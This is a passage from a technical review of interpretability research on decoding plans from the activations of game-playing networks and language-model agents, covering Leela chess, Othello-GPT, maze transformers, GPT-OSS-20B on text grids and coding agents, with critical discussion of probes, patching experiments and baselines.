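*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's target had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. For the seventh move, the effect was small and the probe did only slightly better than on a random network, so the seventh move is probably close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

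Cruz also found that the mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. The layer-12 head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and it matters more in lines that end in checkmate than in those that don't. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head stands out. Probes could also read the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had no clear effect. A decoder using only probe results would treat the opponent's moves and the player's moves as equally important to the network's choice.

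These methods depend on knowing the right line in advance. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, because a network that fails a puzzle may never have represented the solution. They admit that Leela might be looking ahead along some other line when it fails, but say this would be hard to demonstrate without knowing the line. A researcher would not know which square to patch or what label to give the probe. Trying many lines until one fits would also turn up matches by chance.

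In Sokoban, researchers avoided this problem by labelling the activations with what the agent did next. That works less well in chess, because the third move depends on the opponent's reply and Leela computes every move afresh. The filtered puzzles avoid the problem because their known solutions match Leela's own preferred moves. A score of 92% on those puzzles is therefore little evidence of whether the probe could reveal a bad plan.

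Cruz's work on alternative lines offers a partial workaround. He looked for puzzles in which Leela gave at least 30% to each of two first moves and high probability to one continuation after each. He then took the second line from Leela's own probabilities on the later positions. Patching the third move's target in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This suggests that the network takes the consequences of both moves into account, although Cruz says he can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching. Only about 600 of some four million puzzles met his conditions.

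Another option is to start from the candidate moves and work backwards. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, split the computation of a newer Leela network into a large set of simpler features and found the 100 that most affected each of its top two moves. On average, the two sets shared only 7% of their combined features, and under 2% when the network strongly favoured one move. In deeper layers, the influential features were concentrated on the squares that the move leaves and reaches. This method doesn't need a known line, but someone still has to interpret the features, and Lin and colleagues report that language models can't yet do so reliably.

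A language model can also write out a line of play directly. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a language model to Leela's vectors for each square and trained it to produce a best move, a continuation and an explanation. They built it to explain good chess, and its rating rose by more than 900 points as they repeatedly trained it on the results of its own search through candidate moves. The continuation may therefore come from what the language model learned to work out, so it can't count as a readout of Leela's plan.

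### When late layers override the solution

A network may play something else even when researchers know the right line and find it in the network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) showed this with a version of the logit lens, which applies a network's output stage to its intermediate layers. This shows which move Leela would have played if the later layers had added nothing.

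In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solves. They also required Leela to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so that the network could handle the rest of the line.

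The look-ahead still worked on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square was again unusually important, and the same head in layer 12 moved information from it back to the first move's target square. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final MLP displaced it.

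Most of these puzzles (87.3%) involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They computed the direction in activation space that makes Leela favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and shifted the second-to-last layer's activations the opposite way. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

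The push was large, about half the typical length of the activations, but random vectors helped far less. With the push, Leela solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Caution is often right, and puzzles over-represent the positions where it is a mistake. The result supports the explanation but does not show how the network implements the preference.

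Lin and colleagues traced a similar mistake in the newer network. Checkmate was available in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Switching off a single feature, which detects the player's own pawn on one square near the king, raised the checkmate's probability to 90.6%. They attribute the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defence.

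On forgotten puzzles, Leela's training objective would have favored the correct move rather than the safe one. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search that produces Leela's training targets, which put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move.

A plan decoder can therefore be right about the plan and wrong about the action. In a forgotten puzzle, a probe can correctly decode a sacrifice followed by checkmate even though Leela plays a quiet move. The probe then does well when scored against the solution but fails when scored against Leela's behaviour. The probe also needs the first move's target square, which in a solved puzzle comes from Leela's output. In a forgotten puzzle, that output gives the wrong square, so the researcher has to supply the right one.

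A simple check is to compare the first step of the decoded plan with the action the network selects. This would expose every forgotten puzzle, because in those puzzles the decoded first move differs from the selected one. The check can't show in advance whether the network will override a later step, because the network has not yet produced an output for that step.

Reading the plan from an earlier layer doesn't solve the problem either. The second-to-last layer is closer to the search result in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but the final layer works better on solved puzzles.

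### When the input is a list of moves

Leela takes the board as input, whereas several other game-playing transformers, many of them older, take a sequence of tokens, as a language model does, and have to infer the board from it.

The best-known transformer that plays a board game is Othello-GPT, from 2023. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each new disc flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. The network's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, and it predicts a legal next move from the moves so far. As in a language model, the vector at the token "A4" can't change when a later move flips the disc on A4, so the network has to recompute the current board at each new token.

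Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, read the state of all 64 squares from an Othello transformer's vector at a single token. Linear probes that predicted "black", "white" or "empty" reached only 75% accuracy, while non-linear ones reached almost 99%. Linear probes reached 99.6% when the labels were instead "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move.

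The first labels failed because they follow the same-sign pattern, which no weighted sum can represent. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move.

Nanda and colleagues then added the probe's vectors to the activations to change the colour of a disc. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.7 errors without the edit and 0.1 with it, so the network does use this board representation.

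Decoding the board from Othello-GPT does not reveal a plan. The network was trained on random legal moves, so preparing a later move would not have improved its predictions. A plan decoder for this kind of network would need the board first, then a separate label for what comes next. The linear probe for the board alone has 98,304 weights, because every square needs its own set.

Later work strengthened the finding about the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello games and found the board layout in all of them. It is less clear how much the models' predictions depend on this layout. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that the network first updates the board, then finds the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues had found that in the second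 half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board, which suggests that it also has shortcuts.

The doubts are greater in chess. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on chess games written as lists of moves. The models with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary games. The researchers then played against the models, using different strategies to choose legal moves meant to produce an illegal reply. Against most of the models, at least one strategy succeeded in nearly every game.

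One strategy, which chose moves that would cause errors in a linear probe for the board, was among the weaker ones at provoking illegal replies. When it provoked one from a model with plenty of training data, the reply was usually illegal on the probe's board too. In those cases, the correct board could be decoded from the model, but the model's move was inconsistent with it. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of their models. However, their probes read only the last layer, where a network may have finished using the board. Nanda and colleagues edited every layer, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

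### Mazes written as text

Mazes are closer to Sokoban, since solving a maze means finding a route. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies et al., 2023) studies small transformers that receive a maze as a shuffled list of connections between neighbouring cells, followed by the start and the target, and must write out the path one cell at a time. A cell can appear in several connections, anywhere in the list, so no single input position corresponds to it.

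The researchers found a representation of the maze at the token that prompts the network to begin the path. This is the last token before the answer, so the network can use the whole description at that point. Linear probes on this token's vector recovered nearly all the walls by the second layer.

They did not decode the route, as a plan decoder would need to. Their better model wrote a perfect path in 82.4% of 6-by-6 mazes. It chose the first step correctly in 86.7% of cases, but got 99.2% of randomly chosen later steps right when given the correct path up to that point. It was least accurate on the first step, where a correct choice depends most on having already worked out a route.

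It took another year to edit the network's internal representation of the maze, after attempts with linear probes had failed. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, found that heads in the first layer collect each connection at the semicolon that follows it in the list. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and found features for individual connections. Switching such a feature on or off at the semicolons could make the network write a path for a different maze, though adding a connection this way worked better than removing one.

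They also have a likely explanation for the earlier failures. One of their two models represented each connection with two features, one specific to the connection and one active at any semicolon. A probe's direction would mix the two, so an edit would disturb both. The other model, which encoded token positions differently, used a single feature for each connection. The way a transformer encodes token positions can therefore determine whether a simple edit is likely to work.

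Some transformers that move through grids may not plan a route, in which case there is none to decode. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studied a transformer whose input was a list of its past moves and their results. If it planned a path, information about the cells between the agent and the goal should have affected its choice of move. Tests found no sign that the network relied on this information, even though it had learned to reach the goal.

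### What the architecture explains

Chess allows a rough comparison of the two layouts, because researchers have studied both with transformers of similar size. Leela has 109 million parameters, and the models that Balogh and Jelasity trained have 86 million. In Leela, a researcher can look for information about h4 at the position for h4. In the other models, the researcher has to extract the whole board from one vector and may find that the network doesn't use that board. The training also differed, since Leela learned to match the results of a search and the others learned to predict moves in recorded or random games. The comparison still suggests that the input layout causes most of the difficulty in finding where to read.

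The layout also causes failures that have little to do with the game. Many of Balogh and Jelasity's models became unreliable as soon as a game ran longer than any in their training data. Spies and colleagues' network still produced sensible paths when they added connections to a maze by editing its activations, but it failed when they wrote the same connections into the input.

Other difficulties are specific to transformers. The Sokoban network builds its routes mostly by passing information from each square to the next, so a map of arrows describes its plan well. A transformer's attention can link any two squares in one step. The squares between them may hold no information about the route, and the probe then has to look for relations between distant positions.

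A transformer also has a fixed number of layers in which to plan before each output, so Leela can't plan for longer by standing still, as the Sokoban agent can. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) trained small transformers to plan within a single pass and found that they could handle most problems three steps deep, but performance fell rapidly towards zero as the problems got deeper or offered more choices at each step. A language model can get around this limit by writing intermediate steps as text and reading them back, so its activations at any moment may hold only the next piece of the plan.

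## A language model walking through a grid

The chess and maze transformers each learned a single game. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, learned from many kinds of text, and Arghal and colleagues had it walk through grids written out as text. Their setup shares much of what makes Sokoban convenient: a fully visible board, a handful of moves, fixed rules and a best route that a standard search algorithm can compute. But the network has no dedicated place for each square. Their results therefore show fairly directly how losing this spatial alignment affects plan decoding, although the model is also far larger than the earlier networks and writes out its reasoning before each move.

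### The grid as text

The grids range from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes. The prompt explains the symbols and shows the current grid with numbered rows and columns. After some reasoning, the model answers with UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT. A program then moves the agent and sends the model the new grid.

Arghal and colleagues wrote the grids so that each square takes up exactly one token, which means a given square of an 11-by-11 grid always has the same place in the text. This resembles spatial alignment, but the model lacks Leela's bidirectional attention, so the vector at a square's token can draw on the rows above it but not the rows below. If the goal is in the bottom row, no vector in the top row can hold a route to it.

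Only vectors at tokens after the grid can contain information about all of it, so Arghal and colleagues read the vectors at the last three tokens of the prompt, which the chat format inserts just before the model's reply. They read vectors again after the model's reasoning, just before its answer. Each vector has 2,880 numbers, and they compared vectors from layers 7, 15 and 23.

On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves are optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, but a key with no door to open did. The agent picked up this key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. A solver's route would therefore be a poor label for the agent's upcoming moves, so the plan decoder learns from the agent's recorded moves instead, as the Sokoban probes do.

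The researchers also tried hiding squares until the agent came near them. GPT-OSS-20B then ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen, and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model from late 2025, also backtracked needlessly. The researchers left this version for later work because they could not tell a lack of ability from a failure to pursue the goal. The study therefore still shows the agent the whole grid, which is another aid to the agent.

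### Asking about one square at a time

In the Sokoban network, a researcher picks a square by picking a vector. Here the same few vectors have to answer for up to 225 squares, so the question has to name the square. Arghal and colleagues join the square's coordinates to the activation and train a probe on the result:

(activation, *x*, *y*) → agent, goal, wall, open or padding

"Padding" marks coordinates outside the smaller grids, so one probe works for all grid sizes. Running the probe on every pair of coordinates produces a complete map. The researchers call it a cognitive map, after the psychologists' term for an animal's internal map of its surroundings.

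Arghal and colleagues trained a linear probe and a non-linear one, an MLP with 1,024 hidden units. Their conference poster gives the results by grid size. The last two columns show how often the most likely square for the agent or the goal was correct.

| Grid size | Non-linear probe | Linear probe | Agent located exactly | Goal located exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 72.4% | 20.3% | 83% | 80% |
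| 9 × 9 | 69.4% | 28.7% | 45% | 52% |
| 11 × 11 | 74.7% | 31.6% | 42% | 37% |
| 13 × 13 | 70.7% | 27.6% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 × 15 | 69.0% | 39.1% | 40% | 20% |

The non-linear probe gets about 70 to 75% of squares right. The linear probe's best result is 39.1%, according to the paper's text.

The positions in the decoded maps are imprecise. On the largest grids, the probe labels the goal's true square "goal" 87% of the time, but only 7% of the squares with that label are correct, which works out to about 12 "goal" squares per grid. These squares are on average 2.3 steps from the real goal. Some of this imprecision probably comes from the probe. A classifier trained only to maximize accuracy would not label squares "goal" if that label were wrong 93% of the time, so the training may have given rare labels extra weight.

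A follow-up study with a different probe also recovered the agent's position only approximately. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B a single 9-by-9 layout with a key and a locked door, and trained a non-linear probe with a separate output for each square the agent could stand on. In situations not in the training data, the probe identified the agent's exact square 34.8% of the time and was within one step 95.5% of the time.

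In both studies the map was harder to read after the model had reasoned. The coordinate probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and the exact-square figure in the follow-up fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model shifts from the general layout to the next move. That may be so, but the agent hasn't necessarily lost the map. The drop shows only that the last few tokens before the answer contain less information about it. The vectors at the grid's own tokens don't change, and every later token can still attend to them.

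### Does the model store the map non-linearly?

Arghal and colleagues infer from the gap between the two probes that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. This is the usual reading of such a gap, and *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) states it as a general rule. In this case, however, the form of the question explains much of the gap. For each label *c*, the linear probe computes

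score<sub>*c*</sub> = *w<sub>c</sub>* · *h* + *u<sub>c</sub>x* + *v<sub>c</sub>y* + *b<sub>c</sub>*

where *h* is the activation and the other letters, apart from the coordinates, are learned weights. The first term is the same for every square of a given grid, and the terms with *x* and *y* are the same in every grid. Whether "wall" beats "open" therefore depends on which side of a straight line the square falls. The line has the same slope in every grid, and the activation can only shift it. No such line can describe a room with walls on all four sides, let alone a maze, however neatly the model stores the layout.

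The scores fit this explanation. The outer wall of a 7-by-7 grid takes up 24 of the 49 squares, so a probe that always answered "wall" would get at least 49% right, while the linear probe gets 20.3%.

The remedy, which Nanda and colleagues used for Othello, is to drop the coordinates and give each square its own set of weights. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, did this with the same language model, GPT-OSS-20B, on 5-by-5 grids that the agent uncovers as it walks. They trained a linear probe to label each square free, blocked or not yet seen from the last token of the prompt. It labelled 96.28% of squares correctly, compared with about 61% for always giving each square its most common label, and it got all 25 squares right 72.18% of the time. Their grids are smaller, and their prompt gives the model a running record of the known squares, so the two accuracies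 aren't directly comparable. Still, GPT-OSS-20B can evidently represent a layout in a form that a linear probe can decode.

One of Arghal and colleagues' own results supports this. They also trained probes to predict the agent's distance to the goal, which requires no coordinates. Before the agent reasoned, the linear probe explained 42% of the variation in distance and the non-linear probe explained 40%, so the gap between the two probes disappeared.

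A probe with separate weights for each square needs 25 × 3 × 2,880 = 216,000 weights for 25 squares and three labels. Each square's weights are trained only on that square, so the probe loses the weight sharing that kept the Sokoban probe small. Giving the probe each square's coordinates as input restores the sharing, but only if the probe is flexible enough to combine them with the activation, and such a probe can also compute more of the answer itself. Arghal and colleagues compared only these two designs. An intermediate option would be a probe that multiplies a projection of the activation by a projection of the square, much as Jenner and colleagues' chess probe multiplied the vectors of two squares.

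### Judging moves by the decoded map

Researchers can use a decoded map to check whether a bad move was a sensible response to a wrong picture of the grid. Suppose the goal is straight above the agent, but the decoded map puts it to the right. Moving right is then a mistake on the real grid, though it would be correct if the map were accurate.

At each step, Arghal and colleagues decoded a map from the layer 15 activations that preceded the model's reasoning, and placed the agent and the goal on their most likely squares. They then computed the best moves on that map and checked whether the agent's move was among them.

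| Grid size | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that are optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The last column averages 57.9%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the agent's failures comes from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

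The figure is hard to interpret without a chance level, which the paper doesn't give. On most maps one or two of the four moves are optimal, so a move picked at random would count as "correct on the map" between 25% and 50% of the time. The share is highest, at 88.4%, on grids with few walls, where two moves are often equally good and a random move would be most likely to be correct. In the densest mazes it is 37.4%.

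A more basic difficulty is that the agent's moves fit the real grid better than they fit the decoded map at every grid size, though by only 0.2 points on the largest. If the agent acted on the map, its moves should fit the map better. Of the moves that the map marks as mistakes, between 61.1% (on the largest grids) and 86.6% (on the smallest) were correct on the real grid, so the map is usually wrong when it disagrees with a move.

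Arghal and colleagues suspect that forcing a blurred position onto one square discards too much information. On the poster, they allow several likely positions for the agent and the goal, and the maps then account for more of the moves. But every extra position also makes more moves count as correct, so the share of moves explained would rise for almost any agent. The mismatch may also be due to timing, since the map comes from before the reasoning and the model can consult the grid again while it reasons.

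### Ten actions at once

For the plan itself, Arghal and colleagues turned to the label that had failed in Sokoban, the ordered list of upcoming moves. Their decoder works as follows:

1. It takes the three vectors from one layer, either before or after the reasoning, and shrinks each from 2,880 numbers to 1,024.
2. Ten learned vectors, called queries, stand for the first to the tenth action. In a small Transformer with four layers, each query gathers information from the three shrunken vectors.
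3. A final layer turns each query's result into probabilities for the four moves.

The decoder is called "one-shot" because it predicts all ten actions at once. The usual alternative would predict one action, feed it back in and predict the next. That kind of decoder could produce a plausible plan even if the activations held no information beyond the first move. For example, after predicting "right, right", it could add a third "right" because agents often keep going straight. The one-shot decoder can't do this because it can't base a prediction on an earlier one.

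The score is prefix accuracy, the share of trajectories in which the first *N* predicted actions are all correct. For the first action it was 41.5% before reasoning and 66.49% after. For the first five actions it was 7.3%. Another version of the paper gives 40.31% before reasoning and 53.92% after for the first action, but lower accuracy after reasoning for longer prefixes. Accuracy fell from 13% to 9% for four actions and from 6% to 3% for five. Beyond about eight actions, both accuracies are close to zero.

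Whether 7.3% is a lot depends on the comparison. Arghal and colleagues compare it with random guessing among four moves, which gets five in a row right with probability

0.25<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.098%

The decoder does about 75 times better. But random guessing ignores even the direction of the goal. Suppose the goal is up and to the right. On an open grid, every shortest route then consists of moves up and moves right, and someone who knew only those two directions and tossed a coin at each step would score

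0.5<sup>5</sup> ≈ 3.1%

Against this guesser the decoder's advantage shrinks to a factor of about 2.3. The second baseline is an illustration and doesn't appear in the paper. In a maze the guesser would do worse, since the route often leads away from the goal. A guesser that picked one of the two directions and stuck to it could do better. If the agent repeated its previous move 70% of the time (an arbitrary figure), this strategy would get all five moves right with probability 0.5 × 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 12%. So the decoder's 7.3% is compatible with a real five-step plan, but also with a rough idea of where the goal is and a habit of walking straight.

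The score could also understate what the activations hold. If the goal is three squares up and three to the right on an open grid, there are 20 equally short routes. The agent chooses with some randomness, so even a decoder that read its intentions perfectly would often be wrong. One-shot decoding could add more errors. If the activations were evenly split between "right, right, up, up" and "up, up, right, right", each of the ten queries could return a likely move, but the combined sequence could match neither route.

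The result after reasoning shows the decoder's limits more clearly. Arghal and colleagues note that the probability of the chosen action approaches 1 by that point, so the model's choice is nearly always settled. Yet the decoder predicts that action only about two-thirds of the time. The model can attend to its reasoning text, whereas the decoder receives only three vectors from one layer. The decision may be stored elsewhere, or the decoder may have learned to read it badly. Since the decoder misses about a third of the decisions the model has already made, its low scores on later moves can't show that the model has no plan for them.

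The decoder also predicts the sequence's length. It is exactly right in 15.71% of cases before reasoning and 18.85% after, with a median error of one step. The researchers take this as a sign of a coarse plan. But the sequences average 4.93 steps, so if most lengths are close to that, always predicting five would do about as well.

### How much the decoder could work out for itself

The first step of this decoder has 2,880 × 1,024, or about 2.9 million, weights, compared with 160 in the whole Sokoban probe. Four Transformer layers follow, and layers of the usual design would add tens of millions more. The decoder also has far less training data. If each of the 3,000 training trajectories supplies one example, it is trained on at most 30,000 recorded moves, compared with 6.8 million labelled squares in the Sokoban study.

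The main worry is that the decoder, like any powerful probe, could solve part of the maze itself. The activations have been shown to contain the rough positions of the agent and the goal, which may be enough for the decoder to work out a plausible first few moves. Memorising is a smaller worry because the researchers test on separate trajectories.

Arghal and colleagues designed the one-shot format to limit this. It usefully prevents the decoder from basing each predicted action on the previous one, but it doesn't limit how much the decoder computes before it predicts anything. The decoder itself can still compute that the goal is to the right when it processes the query for the third action. In a standard Transformer decoder, the queries also exchange information at every layer, so the decoder could compute a consistent route before it outputs any moves.

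The researchers report only random guessing as a baseline for the plan decoder. Training the same decoder on the grid itself would be equivalent to the Sokoban study's raw-board baseline. A decoder given only the blurred positions of the agent and the goal would provide an even more informative comparison. If it also got five moves right 7.3% of the time, the activations would have contributed no more than those rough positions. Hewitt and Liang's control with random labels would help show how much the decoder can memorise, but not how well it can navigate.

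### Changing the activations

Arghal and colleagues report patching experiments in an appendix. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and kept pairs where the grids shared no optimal move and the model chose well on both. They then copied activations from one run into the other at one of four places: all the grid tokens, only the tokens of the changed squares, the end of the prompt, or the end of the reasoning.

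Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, but copying all layers together did, whether at the grid tokens or just before the action. In a control where both grids called for the same move, copying did not change the move in any of the 144 cases, so the earlier changes were not simply the result of disrupting the model. Arghal and colleagues conclude that no single tested layer holds the information that decides the action.

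The null result of 0 out of 456 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some of these patches had little chance of working. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers, and by layer 23 later tokens have already taken almost all the information they will get from the grid tokens, so changing the grid tokens there is unlikely to matter. A patch at the end of the prompt leaves the grid tokens intact, so the model can still attend to the true positions as it reasons. After the reasoning, the model can still attend to the text that leads up to the chosen move.

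The positive result provides little evidence about planning either. Later tokens get information about the grid only through the vectors at the grid tokens, so replacing those vectors at every layer amounts to giving the model a different grid. Replacing the vectors at every layer for the tokens just before the action transfers whatever information those tokens hold about the next move. Neither patch can distinguish the effect of a route from the effect of a position, because every pair differed in where the agent or the goal was.

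Okcu and colleagues tried gentler edits to the activations of the last tokens in a partly finished reasoning text. Adding a vector associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of the same size. Replacing the activations of up to 12 tokens with those from another run, at the best layer they tested, produced the other run's action in 20.8% of cases. Changing the text had a much larger effect. When they combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave the reasoning's action a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and the prompt's action 0.13 to 0.17.

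Edits to a single layer can work, though. Luo and colleagues first trained a linear probe to read how far the agent would be from the goal after each of the four moves. Adding the probe's directions to the activations had little effect. They then built pairs of prompts that differed in whether one square was blocked, and learned how the activations change when one move becomes better or worse than another. Adding this change at one layer, at the last token of the prompt, altered 16.9% of GPT-OSS-20B's decisions and raised its success from 58 to 64 maps out of 100. Part of the gain may come from their program, which replaces any move into a known obstacle with the valid move the probe scores best. Even so, the altered decisions show that single-layer patching failed because of the patches used, not because of a general property of the model.

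A weak effect from a probe's direction may mean that the probe found only one part of a richer representation that governs the action, or that the model has the information and fails to use it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) argues that this distinction matters less than it seems, because if accurate information is readily available and the action doesn't reflect it, the model has failed to use it either way. That is reasonable for diagnosing bad decisions, but the distinction still matters for plan decoding, because a researcher who wants to know what an agent will do needs the representation that governs the action.

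### What a plan could do in this agent

A plan in the agent's activations cannot persist from one move to the next, because the activations are discarded after each move and the next prompt contains the current grid but no earlier moves or reasoning. Okcu and colleagues, who follow the same set-up, say that the model receives no previous states or actions. If the decoder correctly predicts the fifth move from the activations at the first move, this is because the same model, facing almost the same grid, tends to arrive at the same route again. The Sokoban network, by contrast, carries its plan from one move to the next.

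A plan could still affect the first move, as Jenner and colleagues' patching showed for Leela, which also starts afresh each time. The grid version of that test would block a corridor several squares away without moving the agent or the goal. The first step should then change only if the model has looked that far ahead. Arghal and colleagues did not run this test, and they list establishing causal links as future work.

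The model is also unlikely to have chosen even one move before it reasons. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. The action it would eventually take had an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the text, compared with 0.25 if all four moves were equally likely, and 0.92 over the final quarter. In between, the preferred move changed six times on average, and in the median case it settled about halfway through. It would be odd for a model that hardly favours any first move at the end of the prompt to have a ten-move plan there. The decoder may well be reading the information needed to plan a route: roughly where the agent is, where the goal is and which squares are open.

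Work on a different kind of puzzle suggests that language models do keep such ingredients separate until they need them. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open-weight models short texts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked how Alice and Carol were related. A model could work out Carol's place in the family as it reads, or store the two links and combine them when the question comes. To test which happened, the researchers replaced the vectors for the second statement with those from a text whose first statement was different. If Carol's vectors already contained her relation to Alice, the answer should have followed the other text. It mostly followed the original, so the models were combining stored links when asked, although some answers, especially about families, did shift towards the other text. A model that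 treated a grid this way would have no route in its activations until a step in its reasoning required one.

Luo and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence on the other side. Their linear probes on the last token of the prompt could recover the distance to the goal from every square of the 5-by-5 grid, including squares where a known obstacle forces a detour. A map of distances is nearly a plan, since an agent can reach the goal from any square by always stepping to the neighbour with the lowest number. This map is the closest counterpart in a language model to the Sokoban network's map of arrows. But on so small a grid, a weighted sum over a few obstacles may come close to the right distances by itself.

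The probe ranked the best of the four available moves first in 99.7% of situations, but GPT-OSS-20B chose that move in only 62.3%. A decoder trained on these distances would report a better route than the one the agent takes.

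## Actions without a fixed list: tokens, tool calls and written steps

GPT-OSS-20B could write any text while it reasoned about the grid, but it had to finish with one of four words. A researcher could therefore list every move in advance and train a classifier to choose among them, as in Sokoban. A coding agent has no such list, and it isn't obvious what counts as one action. It could be a token, the name of a tool, a tool call with all its arguments, or a step such as "find the cause", which may take twenty calls.

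### One bug fix at several scales

Suppose a test fails because a program's date parser rejects dates with a space at the end. Ark, the minimal coding agent with five possible actions, runs the tests, searches for `parse_date`, reads `dates.py` and finishes with a patch that strips the space.

Suppose the project has 2,000 files, the model's vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, and each activation vector has 5,120 numbers. A linear probe then needs 5,120 weights for each class, such as a file or a token.

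| Unit of action | Example | Classes | Weights in a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | the next piece of the call | 150,000 | 768 million |
| Tool name | "read a file" | 5 | 25,600 |
| Tool and file | "read `dates.py`" | 2,000 for this tool alone | 10.2 million |
| Complete call | a patch of 100 tokens | more than 10<sup>517</sup> | no usable probe |
| Written step | "find the cause" | as many as the researcher lists | 5,120 per step |

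A probe for the next token would duplicate the model's output layer, which already scores every token in the vocabulary. Tokens further ahead depend heavily on wording, so the fiftieth token from now may change because the model opened with "Let me check" instead of "First, I'll look at".

A probe for tool names needs about as few classes as one for Sokoban. With five tools, there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences of ten calls, but a probe that predicts each position separately needs only 50 scores. However, the decoded plan would be "run tests, search, read, finish", which fits almost any bug.

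Adding the file name makes the plan informative, but the classes no longer apply to every project in the way that "up" applies to every Sokoban level. Another project may have no `dates.py`. A researcher could instead make the file an input, giving the probe the activation and a vector for one file and training it to predict whether the agent will edit that file. The probe would then make 2,000 yes-or-no predictions, one per file, much as the grid probe labelled one pair of coordinates at a time.

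Patches not only form a huge number of classes, but can also differ in text while carrying out the same plan. For example, `text.strip()` and `text.rstrip()` both remove the space at the end, so a probe that predicted one when the agent wrote the other would still have the plan right. Labelling edits by their effect avoids this problem. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) takes this approach, using linear probes on coding agents' activations to decode four properties of the program under repair. It defines the programming horizon as the extent to which the current activations already encode future edits, and measures it by using the probes to predict the program's properties *k* steps later. These labels are the closest counterpart in a coding agent to Sokoban labels, which also describe effects. But many edits leave a given property unchanged, so a probe has to beat a baseline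 that predicts no change. Even then, the probe predicts a state the program will reach, which several sequences of edits could produce.

Written steps are short and informative, but their boundaries are arbitrary. "Reproduce the failure", "run the failing test" and "confirm the bug" may all describe the same tool call. It is also unclear whether "find the cause" ends when the agent opens `dates.py` or when it notices the missing case. In Sokoban, the rules define when each move begins and ends.

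A language-model agent alternates between receiving feedback and responding, which gives researchers a natural unit of analysis. *REVEAL* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reads activations at the end of the previous response, at the end of the new feedback, and at the start and end of the next response. It compares matching moments from successful and failed runs of the same task to obtain a steering vector. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the vector raised the score of Qwen3.6-27B from 33.7% to 39.3%. Because the cycle determines when to read activations, the method doesn't need to identify actions, but this also means it can't show what the agent is about to do.

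### A short list of coarse decisions

Some researchers avoid classes by using decoders that output sentences. More often, researchers keep the probe and use it to predict something simpler, such as whether the model needs a tool at all.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 18 small environments whose tasks test whether a model can do a calculation, knows a fact or can follow a procedure reliably. The tasks range from easy (20 + 20) to practically impossible without a tool (arithmetic with trillions). They first made each model answer without tools and labelled a task "tool needed" if the model failed it. They then trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt, using 900 tasks, and tested it on 2,250 others.

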